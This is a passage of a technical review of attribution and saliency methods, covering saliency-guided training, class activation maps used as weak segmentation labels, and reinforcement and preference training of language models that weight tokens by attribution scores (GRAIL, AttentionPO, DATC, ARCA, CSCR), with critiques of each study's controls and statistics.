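The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predictions are the same and grows as they move apart. If the model gives "cat" 90% on the full photo and 60% on the masked one, with the rest going to "dog", the divergence is about 0.23. Ismail and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 throughout and hid half of each image.

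This loss reduces the attribution scores indirectly, because a model can keep its output steady under random changes to a feature only if it hardly responds to that feature. An attribution penalty, by contrast, includes the scores in the loss.

The published formula sorts gradients by signed value, so it would hide the features with the most negative gradients first. But Ismail and colleagues describe strongly negative gradients as informative, so their code may use absolute values instead.

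The method barely changed accuracy, which went from 99.4% to 99.3% on handwritten digits, 92.0% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10, and 96.6% to 96.9% on bird photographs, according to the *Supplementary Materials*. It increased training time on CIFAR-10 from 47 minutes to about 155.

To test the maps, Ismail and colleagues erased the highest-scoring pixels of the digits and tracked the network's accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly, giving a small area under the accuracy curve. The area was 3,360 with ordinary training and 1,818 with their method. They ran this test only on digits, where black pixels are clearly empty background. Replacing the pixels with the average value, or retraining the network afterwards, gave different curves. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) also lists the replacement value among the choices that affect such tests.

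For text, the method replaces each low-ranked word with the last high-ranked word before it. When Ismail and colleagues removed the highest-scoring words from film reviews, the predicted probability fell by 0.200 after ordinary training and by 0.240 after guided training. The drop grew less on two other tasks, from 0.007 to 0.008 for checking facts and from 0.117 to 0.126 for judging how two sentences relate. On those two tasks, keeping only the highest-scoring words preserved the prediction better with random scores than with plain gradients from either kind of training.

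The text models were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. The time-series results, which include transformers, are less encouraging. Ismail and colleagues used ten synthetic datasets with known informative features and measured precision, the share of high-scoring features that were informative, relative to a random ranking. Guided training raised the precision of the plain gradient from 0.106 to 0.168 for a convolutional network, but for transformers it lowered precision with five of the six attribution methods. According to the supplement, guided training improved recall (the share of informative features that the map finds) for transformers, but in the main paper their average recall fell with four of the six methods.

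One result shows that guided training can remove a systematic artifact. The gradient maps of an ordinary LSTM favour late time steps, even when the useful information comes early. After guided training, the maps highlighted the informative steps wherever they were, probably because late steps contained only noise when the information came early, so the network could lower the loss by ignoring them.

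Two groups have since compared the method with their own. *SaliencyDecor* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour et al., 2026) confirmed the direction of the digit result, with the area falling from 5,353 to 4,459, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.6% to 92.8%. *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bertoin, Sanchez et al., 2024) compared the method with almost the opposite approach, which hides the highest-scoring 1% of a network's internal features. The table gives test accuracy as a percentage, averaged over three runs. The first two datasets contain everyday objects and dogs, and the others aerial or satellite images.

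| Dataset | VGG-16, ordinary | VGG-16, hide lowest | VGG-16, hide highest | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, hide lowest | ResNet-50, hide highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 67.2 | 62.7 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| Imagewoof | 43.7 | 38.0 | 59.6 | 45.8 | 45.6 | 53.6 |
| RSICD | 55.6 | 54.5 | 75.9 | 69.4 | 71.8 | 71.1 |
| RESISC45 | 59.3 | 67.5 | 84.6 | 78.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 |
| PatternNet | 90.4 | 93.7 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.6 |

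Hiding the lowest-scoring features lowered accuracy in six of the ten comparisons, so the claim that the method preserves accuracy is not generally true. Hiding the highest-scoring features did much better on VGG-16, but the two methods also differ in how much they hide and in which layer. Both groups had a reason to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's.

### When the model changes to fit the map

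Suppose a model's score for "dog" is $3h+b$, where $h$ is evidence from the head and $b$ is evidence from the body. The body has the smaller gradient, so guided training replaces it with random values, and the model can keep its output steady by giving the body less weight. If that weight reaches zero, the map correctly gives the body a score of zero, but the model has lost useful evidence and will fail when a fence hides the dog's head.

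A score can also be low by mistake, for instance because the gradient has saturated. Training may then remove the model's reliance on the feature, which makes the low score accurate. The classification loss counteracts this when the model needs the feature, but not when another feature can replace it.

Guided training could also strengthen a shortcut. A network that relies on the grey square in Decoy MNIST may have larger gradients there than on the digit. The method would then hide parts of the digit, leave the square visible and train the network to give the same answer. The map would look cleaner while the network relied more on the square. This is a prediction based on the algorithm. Ismail and colleagues did not test the method on data with a planted shortcut.

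The removal test cannot detect this problem. If one model relies equally on ten pixels and another relies on only three, and each has a perfect map, erasing the three highest-scoring pixels removes 30% of the evidence from the first model and all of it from the second. The second model's accuracy falls faster, although its map is no better. *Reproducibility Study of "Languange-Image COnsistency"* found a similar flaw in the evaluation of LICO, another method that trains classifiers to produce better maps. The evaluation favoured non-robust models, and the study's results did not support LICO's original claims.

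Bertoin and colleagues consider broader maps better, whereas Ismail and colleagues prefer sparser ones. On ImageNet photographs, Bertoin and colleagues' method increased the share of the image scoring at least half the maximum from 1% with ordinary training to 14%. Both groups' methods change the model, so the new maps may be accurate for the changed model, but they don't explain the original any better.

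*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) draws a related distinction between a map made for one fixed classifier, which shows what that classifier uses, and a map trained against a changing pool of classifiers, which shows what any classifier might use.

Ismail and colleagues compared saliency-guided training only with ordinary training. Training a model to give the same answer with half the image hidden could by itself make gradients cleaner, so a run that hid random features would show how much of the effect comes from the ranking.

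### Class activation maps as pixel labels

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image. Drawing outlines by hand is slow, so weakly supervised methods start from photographs with tags such as "dog" or "boat". *Context Patch Fusion With Class Token Enhancement for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Fu, Li and Wu, 2026) describes the usual three stages. First, a classifier learns from the tags, and its class activation maps (CAMs) roughly locate each object. A refinement step then turns the maps into pixel labels, often with a conditional random field, which smooths the labels and moves their boundaries to visible edges. Finally, a segmentation network learns from these labels as if people had drawn them.

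Cai and Abhayaratne (2025), in *Region-CAM*, measured the raw maps on PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of everyday photographs. They again divided the overlap of the predicted and true regions by their combined area, and averaged the result over 20 classes and the background. Plain CAM reached 46.5% and Grad-CAM 44.8% at the best threshold for separating object from background, but finding that threshold requires some true masks. Averaged over all thresholds, the scores fall to 26.8% and 25.6%.

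The errors vary by class. CAM reached 64% on buses but only 29% on boats, perhaps because its maps for boats include water. A boat's thin masts would also lower the figure.

Cai and Abhayaratne's own method reduces errors by averaging scores. It first adds up gradients from several layers, which gives an overlap of 54.1%. It then groups pixels with similar features and gives each pixel its group's average score, which raises the overlap to 60.1% because scattered errors cancel within a group. With five groups per layer instead of ten, the overlap was 58.3%, because some groups contained both object and background and the averaging spread high scores into the background. Some other methods do better. *Know Your Attention Maps* (2025) reports labels with an overlap of 73.7% on the PASCAL VOC validation photographs.

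The last stage, training a segmentation network on the labels, can correct further errors. *Region-Aware CAM* (2025), which describes a system for finding defects on industrial surfaces, reports that this stage improved the results substantially. On one dataset, DeepLabV3, the network used, had a 37.9% overlap with the defects when trained on labels from maps and 53.9% when trained on true masks. On a second dataset, the figures were 57.6% and 60.0%. Training therefore overcame most of the harm from label errors on the second dataset but not on the first.

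### Which label errors training removes

The difference can depend on the kind of error more than on its size. With enough data, a segmentation network learns how often pixels with a given appearance carry the label "dog",

$$g(x_p)=P(\text{label}=\text{dog}\mid x_p),$$

where $x_p$ is everything the network can see at and around pixel $p$. It marks the pixel as dog if this probability is above one half. In effect, it takes a majority vote over all similar pixels in the training set.

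Suppose each photograph has 100 pixels, of which the dog covers 25 and its head 10. The table shows the overlap calculated for an ideal network that can't detect from a photograph whether its label is wrong.

| Error in the labels | Overlap of the labels | Overlap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel has a 30% chance of the wrong label | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Only the head has the label "dog" | 0.40 | 0.40 |
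| The label also covers 25 pixels of grass | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the head in 40% of photographs | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Only the head in 60% of photographs | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The random errors give the worst labels but a perfect network, because 70% of dog pixels are labeled "dog", compared with only 30% of background pixels. Labels that always leave out the body look better, but they train the network to classify a dog's body as background. In the last row, the network's output is worse than the labels it was trained on, because the labels that leave out the body outnumber the complete ones.

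Refinement has the same limit. A conditional random field can remove isolated wrong pixels and move a boundary to the edge of the dog's head, but it has no information indicating that the body is part of the dog.

Many of these systematic errors come from the classifier, not the attribution method. A classifier may need only the head to recognise a dog, or may use water to recognise a boat. A map that highlights these regions is faithful to the classifier but gives the segmentation network a wrong outline, and a better attribution method would reproduce that error more precisely.

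A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization* (2025) describes training networks of different designs to agree. The resulting labels had 47.4% overlap, compared with 26.1% for the best of three single networks. Combining CAMs from different layers clearly improved poor labels but made good ones slightly worse.

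### Disagreement between attribution methods

The choice of attribution method also affects the labels. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad, 2025) applied nine methods to the same ResNet-50 classifier. On PASCAL VOC, the overlap between the Grad-CAM and LIME maps was often below 0.4. The table shows how closely the maps from seven methods and a weighted combination of maps matched the true masks on photographs of birds, everyday objects and underwater scenes. Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM, and KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that hides groups of pixels.

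| Method | Birds | Everyday objects | Underwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Score-CAM | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Occlusion | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| LIME | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Weighted combination | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

The ranking of the methods depends on the dataset. Occlusion is among the weaker methods on everyday objects but second best on the underwater set. The combination beats each individual method on the first two sets, but on the underwater set it falls 0.19 short of Grad-CAM++. It gives more weight to maps that agree with the combined map and concentrate on a small area. This reduces errors peculiar to one method, but a region that most methods miss will count for little even if one method finds it.

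The absolute overlap scores should be treated with caution. Somani and Prasad also report that Grad-CAM covered only 50 to 60% of the object on PASCAL VOC. A map's overlap score cannot exceed the share of the object it covers, so a score of 0.70 cannot come from the same maps and masks. The coverage figures may be based on different masks, since the paper compares the maps with masks from SAM2, a newer version of SAM, while their poster defines coverage with true masks. The table may also include maps already refined with SAM2, because the combination's score of 0.78 matches the 78.4% they report after refinement.

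Somani and Prasad used SAM2 for the refinement, marking the object and background with the highest- and lowest-scoring points of the combined map. The result came close to the 79.4% of a network trained on true masks. They attribute the success to SAM2's corrections and not to the quality of the maps. The original SAM had learned from more than a billion masks, so the result provides little evidence about training on maps alone.

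Somani and Prasad argue that the initial map limits how good the final result can be, and that a segmentation network may "inherit and amplify" a classifier's reliance on water to recognise boats. The limit holds when the labels always leave out the same part of an object, but training can improve on labels with random errors. They did not measure amplification, because they kept SAM2 fixed and trained no segmentation network on the maps.

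*DeepFaith* (2025) describes a system that collects maps from 14 attribution methods for 20,000 images, discards any map that does badly on one of ten faithfulness measures, and trains a network to reproduce the rest. The system scored better than the original methods on an average of ten such measures. The filter can remove errors that these measures detect, but the network will learn any error that they miss.

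### The same distinction for training weights

Random errors in training weights average out over many rollouts, but systematic errors remain. A method with noisy scores could therefore be safer for training than one whose scores look stable but always overweight the same phrase.

A segmentation network can learn a perfect outline from imperfect labels because it in effect takes a majority vote over them. Attribution scores used as training weights get no such correction. They multiply the updates directly, so even a small systematic error changes the average update. Random errors cancel only if they are unrelated to the rest of the update, for example to whether the answer was correct.

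Later processing can turn a random error into a systematic one. If a token should have a weight of 1 and its score gives 0 or 2 with equal probability, the average weight is correct. With a lower limit of 0.5, like the one in GRAIL, the weight becomes 0.5 or 2, and the average rises to 1.25. More rollouts would then bring the average closer to 1.25 rather than to 1.

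## Language-model training that weights tokens by attribution

GRAIL, which Pala and colleagues published in June 2026, measures how sensitive the final answer of a mathematical solution is to each token. The score is

$$s_t=\left\lVert \frac{\partial L_{ans}}{\partial e_t}\odot e_t\right\rVert_2 ,$$

where $e_t$ is the token's embedding and $L_{ans}$ is the negative log probability of the answer. This is gradient times input, except that GRAIL takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries instead of adding them up.

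The resulting score has no sign, so it can't show whether a token made the answer more or less likely. Suppose a solution states that the answer must be positive and then ends with a negative number. The statement lowered the probability of the wrong answer, but if its score is large, GRAIL penalises it as heavily as the step that caused the mistake. The missing signs also matter for randomization tests. The text scores of Kokhlikyan and colleagues passed such a test because signed entries could cancel, whereas squared entries can't. Pala and colleagues report no randomization test.

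GRAIL then standardises the logarithms of the scores within each rollout. It clips the resulting weights, which average about 1, to between 0.5 and 5.0 and applies a stop-gradient.

### Weights that depend on position

When Pala and colleagues averaged the weights by position, they found a U shape, with peaks in the first and last tenth of the reasoning. They attribute the peaks to the architecture. Every later token can attend to the opening tokens, and the closing tokens come just before the answer, so both groups get large gradients "regardless of their semantic content". GRAIL leaves this artifact in the weights. If a model opens every solution with "Let me work through this", the phrase will tend to get an above-average weight in every rollout, so more rollouts will not remove the error.

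In the middle of the reasoning, the average weight was about 1 or slightly lower in correct rollouts and higher in wrong ones. Pala and colleagues suggest that the extra weight marks the places where the reasoning failed. An average over many rollouts can't confirm this, because it doesn't show whether the weight in any individual rollout is concentrated around the mistake. Standardising also keeps each rollout's average weight near 1, so higher weights in the middle may only mean that the peaks at the ends are lower.

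Pala and colleagues did correct other weights by hand. The answer tokens often score low, so they always get the maximum weight of 5.0. The marker that opens the answer can score high merely because it is close to the answer, so it gets a weight of 1. Tokens after the answer, including the one that ends the response, can't influence the answer, so they score close to zero. They also get a weight of 1, because weaker updates might leave the model less certain about when to stop.

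The rule that gives answer tokens a weight of 5.0 could matter more than it seems, because reasoning tokens almost never reach that weight. The largest weights in nearly every solution are therefore set by hand. In a wrong rollout, the rule multiplies the penalty on the wrong answer by five, and would do so even if every other weight were 1. The effect may still be small, because updates shrink as a token's probability approaches 1, and a model often assigns a probability near 1 to an answer it has just derived.

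Tokens after the answer can affect the weights of the other tokens, even though their own weights are reset, because the published formula computes the mean and standard deviation over all tokens in the response. Suppose 5 of 500 tokens follow the answer and score zero, and the formula adds $10^{-8}$ to each score before taking logarithms. If the other tokens score around 0.001, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in their logarithms, the five tokens raise the standard deviation to about 1.9. This brings the weights of the other tokens about a fifth closer together.

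### Where GRAIL's gains come from

Pala and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for 200 steps and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems, sampling three solutions per problem. GRAIL's average accuracy was higher than GRPO's for every model, by 2.6 to 4.3 points (3.60 on average).

This average counts each test set equally, so small sets have a large influence. AIME 2024, a competition for school students, has only 30 problems. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on it rose from 36.7% to 47.8%, or 10 more correct solutions out of 90, which accounted for 1.9 points of the model's 4.3-point average gain. OctoThinker-3B produced 17 more correct solutions out of 120 on another competition, which accounted for 2.4 points of its 3.6-point average gain.

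Pala and colleagues report a p-value of $1.3\times10^{-8}$ from a test on 30 pairs of scores, one for each model and test set. But each model's six scores come from the same training run, so they are not independent. If each model were equally likely to favour either method, the chance of all five favouring GRAIL would be 1 in 32. The comparison also gave GRAIL more computing time. GRAIL took 49 to 60% longer to train, and in that time GRPO could have run for about 300 steps instead of 200.

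The gain also depends on which rollouts get the weights. The table gives average percentage accuracy on the six sets.

| Rollouts with GRAIL weights | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 55.20 | 57.72 |
| Correct only | 53.33 | 58.20 |
| Wrong only | 58.86 | 62.04 |
| All | 58.15 | 58.79 |

The main results for both models come from weighting tokens only in wrong rollouts. Pala and colleagues compared the variants on the same six test sets they used for the main results, so choosing the best variant probably overstates the gain. When they weighted all rollouts, which they call the "cleanest formulation", Qwen3-8B gained 1.1 points instead of 4.3. When they weighted only the correct rollouts, Qwen3-4B scored lower than it did with ordinary GRPO.

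They conclude that the score is better at finding errors than at finding decisive correct steps. If so, weighting the correct rollouts as well as the wrong ones should do little harm. But on Qwen3-8B it removed three quarters of the gain, even though weighting the correct rollouts alone had raised accuracy slightly. The two weightings may interact, or accuracy may vary by several points between runs. Weighting only the wrong rollouts also breaks the symmetry that otherwise keeps filler words such as "So" from drifting, and none of these tests would detect this drift.

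Pala and colleagues list a single random seed and report no run with random or shuffled weights. Their closest thing to a substitution control is a set of runs on Qwen3-4B that took the gradient at deeper layers instead of at the input embeddings. Average accuracy fell from 58.2% at the embeddings to 56.0% after the first layer, 55.1% in the middle of the network and 53.4% at the next-to-last layer. Unless these differences are noise, some weights are worse than equal ones. The runs don't show how much of GRAIL's gain would remain with random weights.

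Outcome-grounded advantage reshaping (OAR) uses a similar idea. Its gradient version adds random noise to the embeddings, measures how much the model's distribution over outcomes changes, and computes token scores from the gradient of that change. In Pala and colleagues' experiments, it beat GRPO by 2.2 points on Qwen3-4B but scored 2.0 points below GRPO on Qwen3-8B. They attribute GRAIL's advantage to its more direct gradient. With one run per model, the reversal could also be due to chance or uneven tuning.

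### Attention weights for preference training

Before GRAIL, researchers had already used a model's internal signals to assign credit to tokens. In 2024, Attention-Based Credit took a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people would like a response, and used its attention to turn one score for a whole response into rewards for individual tokens. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to training without a reward model.

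Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a judge has preferred one to the other. Huang and colleagues add a weight to each token:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[R(y_w)-R(y_l)]\big),\qquad R(y)=|y|\sum_t a_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response to the prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the other, $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\pi_{ref}$ is the model before training. The weights $a_t$ add up to 1 in each response. Setting them all to $1/|y|$ gives ordinary DPO.

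The derivation follows that of DPO, which starts from the goal of earning a high reward $r$ while staying close to the original model. For that goal, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

A standard model of preferences gives $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ as the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference, and the resulting loss contains no separate reward. Huang and colleagues replace each log probability with the weighted sum $\log\tilde\pi(y\mid x)=|y|\sum_t a_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ and repeat these steps.

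The repetition is not exact, because the model still samples its responses from $\pi$ and not from $\tilde\pi$. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a limit on the distance between their solution and the true optimum. If responses have an average length of $\bar T$ tokens under every policy involved, the limit is

$$2\sqrt{\delta\,C\,\bar T},$$

where $\delta$ is the largest deviation of a weight from the average, as a multiple of the average, and $C$ is the largest change in any token's log probability. The distance can never exceed 1, so the limit is informative only when it is below 1. For $\bar T=357$, about the average length in one of their datasets, and a modest $\delta$ of 10, that requires $C$ to be below 0.00007. Hardly any useful training would satisfy this, so the derivation motivates the loss but doesn't guarantee that it finds a good policy.

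$a_t$ multiplies each token's update in the gradient, just as a training weight does in GRPO. It also enters $R$, which determines how strongly the model trains on the whole pair, so a wrong weight on one token affects the updates to all the others.

Huang and colleagues get the weights by asking the original model which of the two responses is better. Their method, AttentionPO, takes the last layer's attention from the verdict, "A" or "B", to every token of the responses and averages it over attention heads and over two runs with the responses in opposite order. Because the original model doesn't change, the weights can't grow through a feedback loop.

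The raw weights contain a known artifact called an attention sink, in which transformers direct a large share of attention to the first token, whatever it is. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the first token took 8.25% of the total. AttentionPO resets that token's weight to the average, but other patterns remain. The tokens with the highest average weights include "Yes", "No", "True" and "False", perhaps because these words resemble a verdict. They could also rank high because they often appear in short responses, since the average weight is 0.1 in a response of ten tokens and 0.002 in one of 500.

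The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are the percentage of comparisons won against versions of GPT-4, with AlpacaEval corrected for length. MT-Bench scores range from 1 to 10.

| Training | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 6.78 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 49.0 | 6.73 | 54.0 |
| AttentionPO | 60.8 | 7.19 | 52.1 |
| AttentionPO, attention sink left in | 61.1 | 6.93 | 51.6 |
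| AttentionPO, attention rollout | 54.8 | 6.71 | 48.2 |
| AttentionPO, weights from a weaker model | 48.5 | 6.99 | 45.7 |
| TI-DPO | 35.4 | 6.80 | 38.7 |

AttentionPO beat DPO clearly on AlpacaEval and slightly on MT-Bench, but not on Arena-Hard. With a less thoroughly trained Llama model, AttentionPO scored higher than DPO on Arena-Hard (49.7% against 38.5%) but slightly lower on AlpacaEval (21.6% against 22.9%). The AttentionPO model's Arena-Hard responses were a quarter longer than the DPO model's, so length may explain some of the gain. Huang and colleagues dismiss length as an explanation because some other methods produced even longer responses.

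They report no run with random weights, but two of their variants give some evidence of how much the weights matter. Leaving the attention sink in place gave the first token of a typical response about 30 times the average weight, and the results hardly changed. A large error on one token per response can therefore be nearly harmless. But taking all the weights from a weaker model removed the entire AlpacaEval gain over DPO. Since the loss and the data were the same, the gain seems to depend on the weights, though each comparison rests on a single training run.

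Token-importance guided direct preference optimisation (TI-DPO) uses gradients instead of attention. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the method takes the largest logit at the last token of a response and computes its gradient with respect to every earlier token. It then combines the size of this gradient with a bell-shaped curve over position. The curve gives every word at a given position the same weight, so the method deliberately builds a positional pattern into the weights.

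The gradient comes from a single logit, so a shift common to all the logits can change the gradient without changing any prediction. The choice of logit is also odd, because after the last word of a response the model's top prediction will often be to stop. The score may therefore measure how much each word contributed to stopping rather than to the quality of the response.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, TI-DPO scored close to the untrained model. They tried several learning rates and numerical formats but could not explain the result. TI-DPO's inventors had used other data and tasks, so the method failed to transfer to a new setting, but this does not refute their results.

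### Gradients from a reward model

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* describes DATC, a method whose token scores can be positive or negative. It trains models to follow general instructions, using a frozen reward model to rate their responses. A backward pass through the reward model gives the gradient of the reward at every token. DATC uses this gradient to estimate whether making the token in the response more likely would raise or lower the reward.

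The formula is simplest when the model is choosing between two words. If it wrote a word that had probability $p$, and the reward model's gradient suggests that this word is better than the alternative by $\Delta$, the credit works out as

$$d=2p(1-p)^2\Delta .$$

For $p=0.5$ and $\Delta=1$, the credit is 0.25, or −0.25 if the written word is the worse one. For a nearly certain word with $p=0.99$, the credit is only 0.0002, because the word's probability can hardly rise further.

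With $T$ tokens in the response and an advantage of $A$, the weights are

$$w_t=T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{A d_j/\tau}} .$$

The weights average 1, and the method raises $\tau$ until they all lie between 0.25 and 4. Helpful words get the largest weights in a good response, but harmful words get them in a bad one because $A$ is negative. GRAIL's score is unsigned, so it can't distinguish helpful words from harmful ones.

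DATC's average scores were higher than GRPO's on all four measures for all four models. The gains were large for models with little earlier training. For Qwen3-14B-Instruct, which already did well, AlpacaEval rose only from 72.8% to 73.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 over three seeds. DATC increased computing time by 6 to 9%. The table gives percentage win rates for Qwen3-14B-Base. P2T uses gradients from the same reward model to estimate the effect of replacing each token.

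| Weights | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (GRPO) | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| P2T | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| DATC | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| DATC, shuffled within each response | 32.6 | 27.0 |
| DATC, size of the gradients only | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The shuffled run is a good substitution control because each response keeps the same set of weights. On AlpacaEval, DATC beat equal weights by 12.2 points and shuffled weights by 17.0, so shuffled weights scored 4.8 points below equal weights. The gain therefore depended on which tokens got the large weights. The paper states three seeds only for DATC, but the 17-point gap is too large to be explained by the variation between those seeds.

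The collapse in the last row doesn't prove that a score without a sign is useless, because the way that run weighted gradients could also explain it. The run multiplied the size of the gradients by the advantage, so large gradients received more weight in good responses and less in bad ones. Gradients are larger when the model writes an improbable word, so the run reinforced such words strongly in good responses and suppressed them weakly in bad ones.

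Consider a word with probability 0.2 at a point where the advantage is equally often +1 and −1. If its weight is 4 in good responses and 0.25 in bad ones, the average of advantage times weight is $(4-0.25)/2=1.875$. If the common alternative gets the reverse weights, its average is −1.875, and the expected update to the rare word's logit is

$$0.2\times0.8\times(1.875+1.875)=0.6 .$$

With equal weights it would be zero. By this calculation, training makes improbable words more common regardless of their quality, and that alone could ruin a model's writing. GRAIL, which gives high-scoring tokens more weight when the response is wrong, does not have this fault.

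### Signals that concentrate on a few tokens

Other common scores need no extra backward pass, such as surprisal, which is the negative log probability of the written token, and the drop in the model's uncertainty after a token. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues in *ARCA* that such scores degenerate when training uses LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small addition to them. The addition changes the output probabilities only slightly, so the scores mostly reflect the original model. After normalisation, the scores may become almost equal or concentrate on very few tokens.

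ARCA instead measures where the addition acts. Its score is the distance between the last layer's internal representation of a token with the addition switched on and with it switched off, $\lVert h_t^{\text{adapted}}-h_t^{\text{base}}\rVert_2$. Lafuente-Mercado compared the methods on Qwen3-1.7B with 100 training steps and 200 test problems. To measure concentration, he computed an effective share of tokens,

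$$\frac{\big(\sum_t w_t\big)^2}{T\sum_t w_t^2},$$

which is 100% for equal weights and 5% if 5 of 100 tokens share all the weight equally. The accuracy column counts one solution per problem, and the last column counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds.

| Weights | Effective share (%) | Accuracy (%) | Solved in four attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 62.0 | 67.5 |
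| Surprisal | 5.2 | 52.0 | 65.0 |
| Drop in uncertainty | 7.3 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| Change from the original model | 5.5 | 56.5 | 67.0 |
| ARCA | 33.4 | 59.0 | 68.0 |

The first three signals concentrated on very few tokens, but the comparison doesn't show that LoRA caused this. Most tokens in a text are easy to predict, so surprisal would probably be concentrated in a fully trained model too, and the study includes no such model. A less concentrated signal also doesn't necessarily assign credit better. Equal weights gave the highest accuracy, three points above ARCA, though that gap is only six of the 200 problems, measured with one seed.

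ARCA's score also shows where training has already changed the model, not where it should change it. Tokens that the addition affects strongly get larger updates, which could further strengthen its effect on them. This feedback could amplify an artifact, and Lafuente-Mercado does not report whether the weights grew more uneven during training.

Limiting the weights prevents extreme concentration. Weights that average 1 and lie between 0.25 and 4, as in DATC, have an effective share of at least 31%. GRAIL's weights, excluding those set by hand, have a standard deviation of about 0.5 around 1 and an effective share of about 80%.

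### Giving sensitive tokens less credit

*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* first tests another common signal. Some methods show the model extra information about a solution, such as the correct answer, and use the resulting change in each token's probability to judge whether the token was good. If this works, telling the model that a solution is right and telling it that the same solution is wrong should shift token probabilities in opposite directions.

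The test used 400 solutions to 100 problems. One prompt described the solution as correct, brilliant and flawless, and the other described it as wrong, careless and incoherent. The model recomputed the probability of every token in the same solution under each prompt. For 82 to 85% of the tokens, the probability hardly changed under either prompt, and for 8 to 10% it changed noticeably under both. Of the tokens affected by both prompts, 91 to 96% shifted in the same direction.

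The shifts are therefore weak evidence of whether a solution is right. The most affected tokens were words like "But", "So", "Let" and "Wait", while digits and mathematical symbols were hardly affected. Three other pairs of prompts, including one with correct and incorrect reference solutions, led to the same conclusion. The common shift may come largely from adding any evaluation before the solution, which could change the expected style. An irrelevant prompt of the same length would help test this.

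The proposed method, CSCR, reduces the credit of the sensitive tokens. Its score $s$ is the larger of the two changes in log probability, ignoring signs. Tokens with a score below 0.05 keep a weight of 1, and the others get

$$w=1-0.2\left(1-e^{-10(s-0.05)}\right).$$

A score of 0.15 gives a weight of 0.87, and no weight falls below 0.8. The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1 in each response.

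Averaged over five sets of competition problems, CSCR raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 49.0% with GRPO to 53.7%, and that of Qwen3-4B from 71.2% to 73.3%. GRPO alone had improved the smaller model by only 1.3 points, so the further gain from CSCR was more than three times as large. This is surprising, because CSCR reduces the weights of fewer than a fifth of the tokens, and by at most 20%.

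In stronger versions, where the maximum reduction was 50 or 100%, the reward fell almost to zero and the responses became shorter. In another experiment, the shift, instead of the reward, set the direction of the update for tokens with large shifts. This reversed the update for only 1.5 to 5% of tokens, but all runs collapsed within about 30 updates and the models repeated words such as "the" and "but". A small systematic error can therefore make a model collapse when it reverses the updates of individual tokens, though a positive weight can't cause such a reversal.

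### Why opposite rules might both help

GRAIL gives sensitive tokens more credit and CSCR gives them less, yet both beat GRPO. But GRAIL's score measures how much the final answer depends on a token, while CSCR's measures how much a token depends on the prompt.

CSCR and GRAIL may both favour "26" over "So" in the sentence "So 36 − 10 = 26" in the middle of a solution. The preceding text almost determines "26", so praise or criticism in the prompt hardly changes its probability, and CSCR does not reduce its credit. GRAIL gives "26" a high weight if the answer depends on it. "So" may depend strongly on the prompt, which would reduce its credit under CSCR, and have little effect on the answer, which would give it a low weight under GRAIL. The two methods would still disagree about the opening words of a solution, which GRAIL tends to weight highly because of their position. Neither paper compares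 the two scores on the same solutions, so how much they agree is unknown.

CSCR conflicts more sharply with methods that favour uncertain tokens. *CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) ranks the tokens of each response by how uncertain the model was before writing them and gives the most uncertain ones the largest weights. In correct responses, the weight halves with each further tenth of the ranking, down to a minimum of 0.1. This raised Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy, averaged over three seeds, by 7.7 points over DAPO on a set of 500 problems and by 9 to 11 points on two competitions.

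Their reasoning starts from what they call the forking value of a position, the variance of the chance of success over the words the model might write next. It is the product of two factors:

$$\nu=C\kappa,\qquad C=1-\sum_k\pi_k^2 .$$

$C$ is the chance that two independent choices of the next word would differ, and $\kappa$ is half the average squared difference in success between two different choices. Suppose two words are equally likely and lead to success 90% and 50% of the time. Then $C$ is 0.5, $\kappa$ is $\tfrac12(0.4)^2=0.08$, and the forking value is 0.04. If the model is certain of the next word, the forking value is zero no matter how important the word is.

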